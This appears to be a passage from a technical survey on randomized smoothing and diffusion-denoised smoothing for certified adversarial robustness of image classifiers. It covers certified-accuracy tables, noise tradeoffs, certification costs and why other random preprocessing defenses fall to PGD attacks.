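The table gives certified accuracy in percent at several $\ell_2$ radii. For each radius, the last row gives the best earlier result that Carlini and colleagues list for any smoothing method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
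|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, classifier trained on noise | 61.0 | 43.0 | 22.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 12.0 |
| Salman and colleagues, trained denoiser | 56.0 | 41.0 | 19.0 | 33.0 | 14.0 | no result |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion denoiser | 76.7 | 63.0 | 32.1 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 13.1 |
| Best earlier result | 74.9 | 63.4 | 39.8 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 23.4 |

On ImageNet, the diffusion denoiser was far ahead at small radii but behind at large ones. The comparison isn't quite even, since the classifiers used with the denoiser had been pretrained on larger datasets. When Carlini and colleagues used a WideResNet-28-10 trained only on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on denoised images, its certified accuracy was 63.8% at a radius of 0.5.

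Diffusion purifiers kept 68% to 78% accuracy under exact-gradient attacks with the same budget. Stronger attacks could still lower those figures but not the certified 63.8%, apart from the small chance that any given certificate is wrong.

Carlini and colleagues found that a single denoising step keeps the image recognizable more often than many steps that each add fresh noise, as in DiffPure. Repeated steps produce sharper pictures but tend to add details that belong to another class.

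Fresh noise seems to be the main problem, because an 18-step deterministic sampler did better than the single step. At $\sigma = 1$ it raised the WideResNet's accuracy on noisy images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 network evaluations per copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found a similar effect on ImageNet, where extra random denoising steps increased the variance of the result and lowered clean accuracy.

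Carlini and colleagues also investigated why diffusion models outperform purpose-built denoisers. A denoiser trained only at $\sigma = 0.5$ gave 60.1% accuracy at that noise level, while a diffusion model trained on the full range of noise levels gave 72.3%. Training on other noise levels evidently improves accuracy at $\sigma = 0.5$.

### Accuracy lost at high noise

The radius scales with $\sigma$, but a larger $\sigma$ makes the images harder to recognize. The table shows this tradeoff for the diffusion denoiser on ImageNet. The second column gives natural accuracy, and the columns after it give certified accuracy at each radius.

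| Noise σ | Natural | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the limited number of copies. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 per ImageNet image, which caps the radius at 3.2σ.

A defender has to choose one $\sigma$ for all images, even though the best $\sigma$ differs from image to image. Choosing it separately for each image is risky, because an attacker might change the choice as well as the label. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if $\sigma$ is constant within the certified distance of the image. The method uses one smoothed classifier to predict the best $\sigma$ and certify that prediction, then a second to label the image with that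 $\sigma$. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and their error probabilities add up.

This takes about 60% more computation at test time. On CIFAR-10, it improved certified accuracy over earlier methods with input-dependent noise by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These gains are relative, so a 20% gain would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to 48%.

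### Results from 2024 to 2026

Another way to improve certified accuracy is to prepare the classifier for the denoiser's mistakes. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma\,(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise the defender added and $\hat\epsilon$ is the diffusion model's estimate of it. Any error in the estimate moves the image away from those the classifier was trained on, and the effect grows with $\sigma$. They search for the noise that causes the most damaging error, much as PGD searches for a perturbation, and train the classifier on the results. They report the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

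A diffusion model can also replace the classifier. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) used one to classify noisy images directly. Without extra data, they certified more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25 and more than 70% at 0.5. The fine-tuned version of the method by Carlini and colleagues had reached 79.3% and 65.5% at the same radii, using a classifier pretrained on other images.

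*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains for the $\ell_1$ norm. On CIFAR-10 its certified accuracy is 84.3% at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, while the best earlier method in its comparison falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. It also speeds up certification almost tenfold. But it calculates how the noise spreads through a locally linear approximation of the network, so its certificate applies to the real network only if the approximation error is also bounded. These figures therefore need more scrutiny than those from counting votes.

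### What a certificate costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics card. Certification takes longer with a diffusion denoiser. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on a more powerful card, so the 100,000 copies needed for one certificate take about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set takes two weeks. For ImageNet they report 1.5 seconds per image, so 10,000 copies would take about four hours.

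A user who wants only the label, without a certificate, needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues labeled an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions by perturbing an image until the vote is almost tied, even when the perturbation stays inside the certified radius.

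*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates that hold with certainty, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering this chance takes many more copies. The second claim seems overstated. With the same 100,000 copies, lowering the chance from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy barely depended on the error rate they allowed. The amount of computation is the more serious obstacle, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that take less computation.

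### Why random preprocessing is not enough

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that other kinds of random preprocessing generally don't help, even though the certificate depends on random noise. They first repeated published attacks on five randomized defenses but replaced expectation over transformation with a single random draw per step. With smaller or unchanged step sizes, and in some cases more steps, plain PGD succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. For one defense, 200 gradient computations were enough, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. Each PGD step uses a different draw, so a long attack already averages over the randomness.

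Gao and colleagues describe a trade-off for defenses that are random enough to make averaging worthwhile. The defender wants the classifier to give the right label for every random draw, but the closer it gets to doing so, the less the randomness protects it.

Their example has one input value, drawn from a normal distribution centered at +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier uses only the sign of the input. The defense adds random noise with an average of 1. The defender can then retrain the classifier to subtract that average, and finally take a majority vote over many draws of the noise. The table evaluates their formulas for an attacker who can move the input by 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

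| Version | Natural accuracy | Correct labels that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues use the robustness measure in the third column, where the noise seems to help until the defender restores the natural accuracy. It seems to help because the defense gets more labels wrong before any attack, which leaves the attacker fewer correct ones to overturn. By the usual definition of robustness, in the last column, the noise never helps.

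They found the same pattern on Imagenette. After they fine-tuned a classifier on randomly transformed images, its natural accuracy rose above 90% and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Adding Gaussian noise, as in randomized smoothing, also protected less after fine-tuning. These results don't contradict the certificates, because the attack's $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 at 224 × 224 pixels allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of up to about 12, far outside any certified radius.

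In their blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues call randomized smoothing "the only exception" among random preprocessing defenses in the white-box setting, because it can certify the robustness a decision already has. In their example, the majority vote gives the same labels as the original classifier, and the formula of Cohen and colleagues returns the exact distance from the input to the point where the label changes, whatever the noise level, so smoothing measures the classifier's robustness without increasing it. With a neural network, the vote does change the decision boundary, and the defender can enlarge the certified radius by making the denoiser and classifier more accurate on noisy images. Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from their attacks that defenses rarely benefit from randomness unless they use it in a principled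 way.
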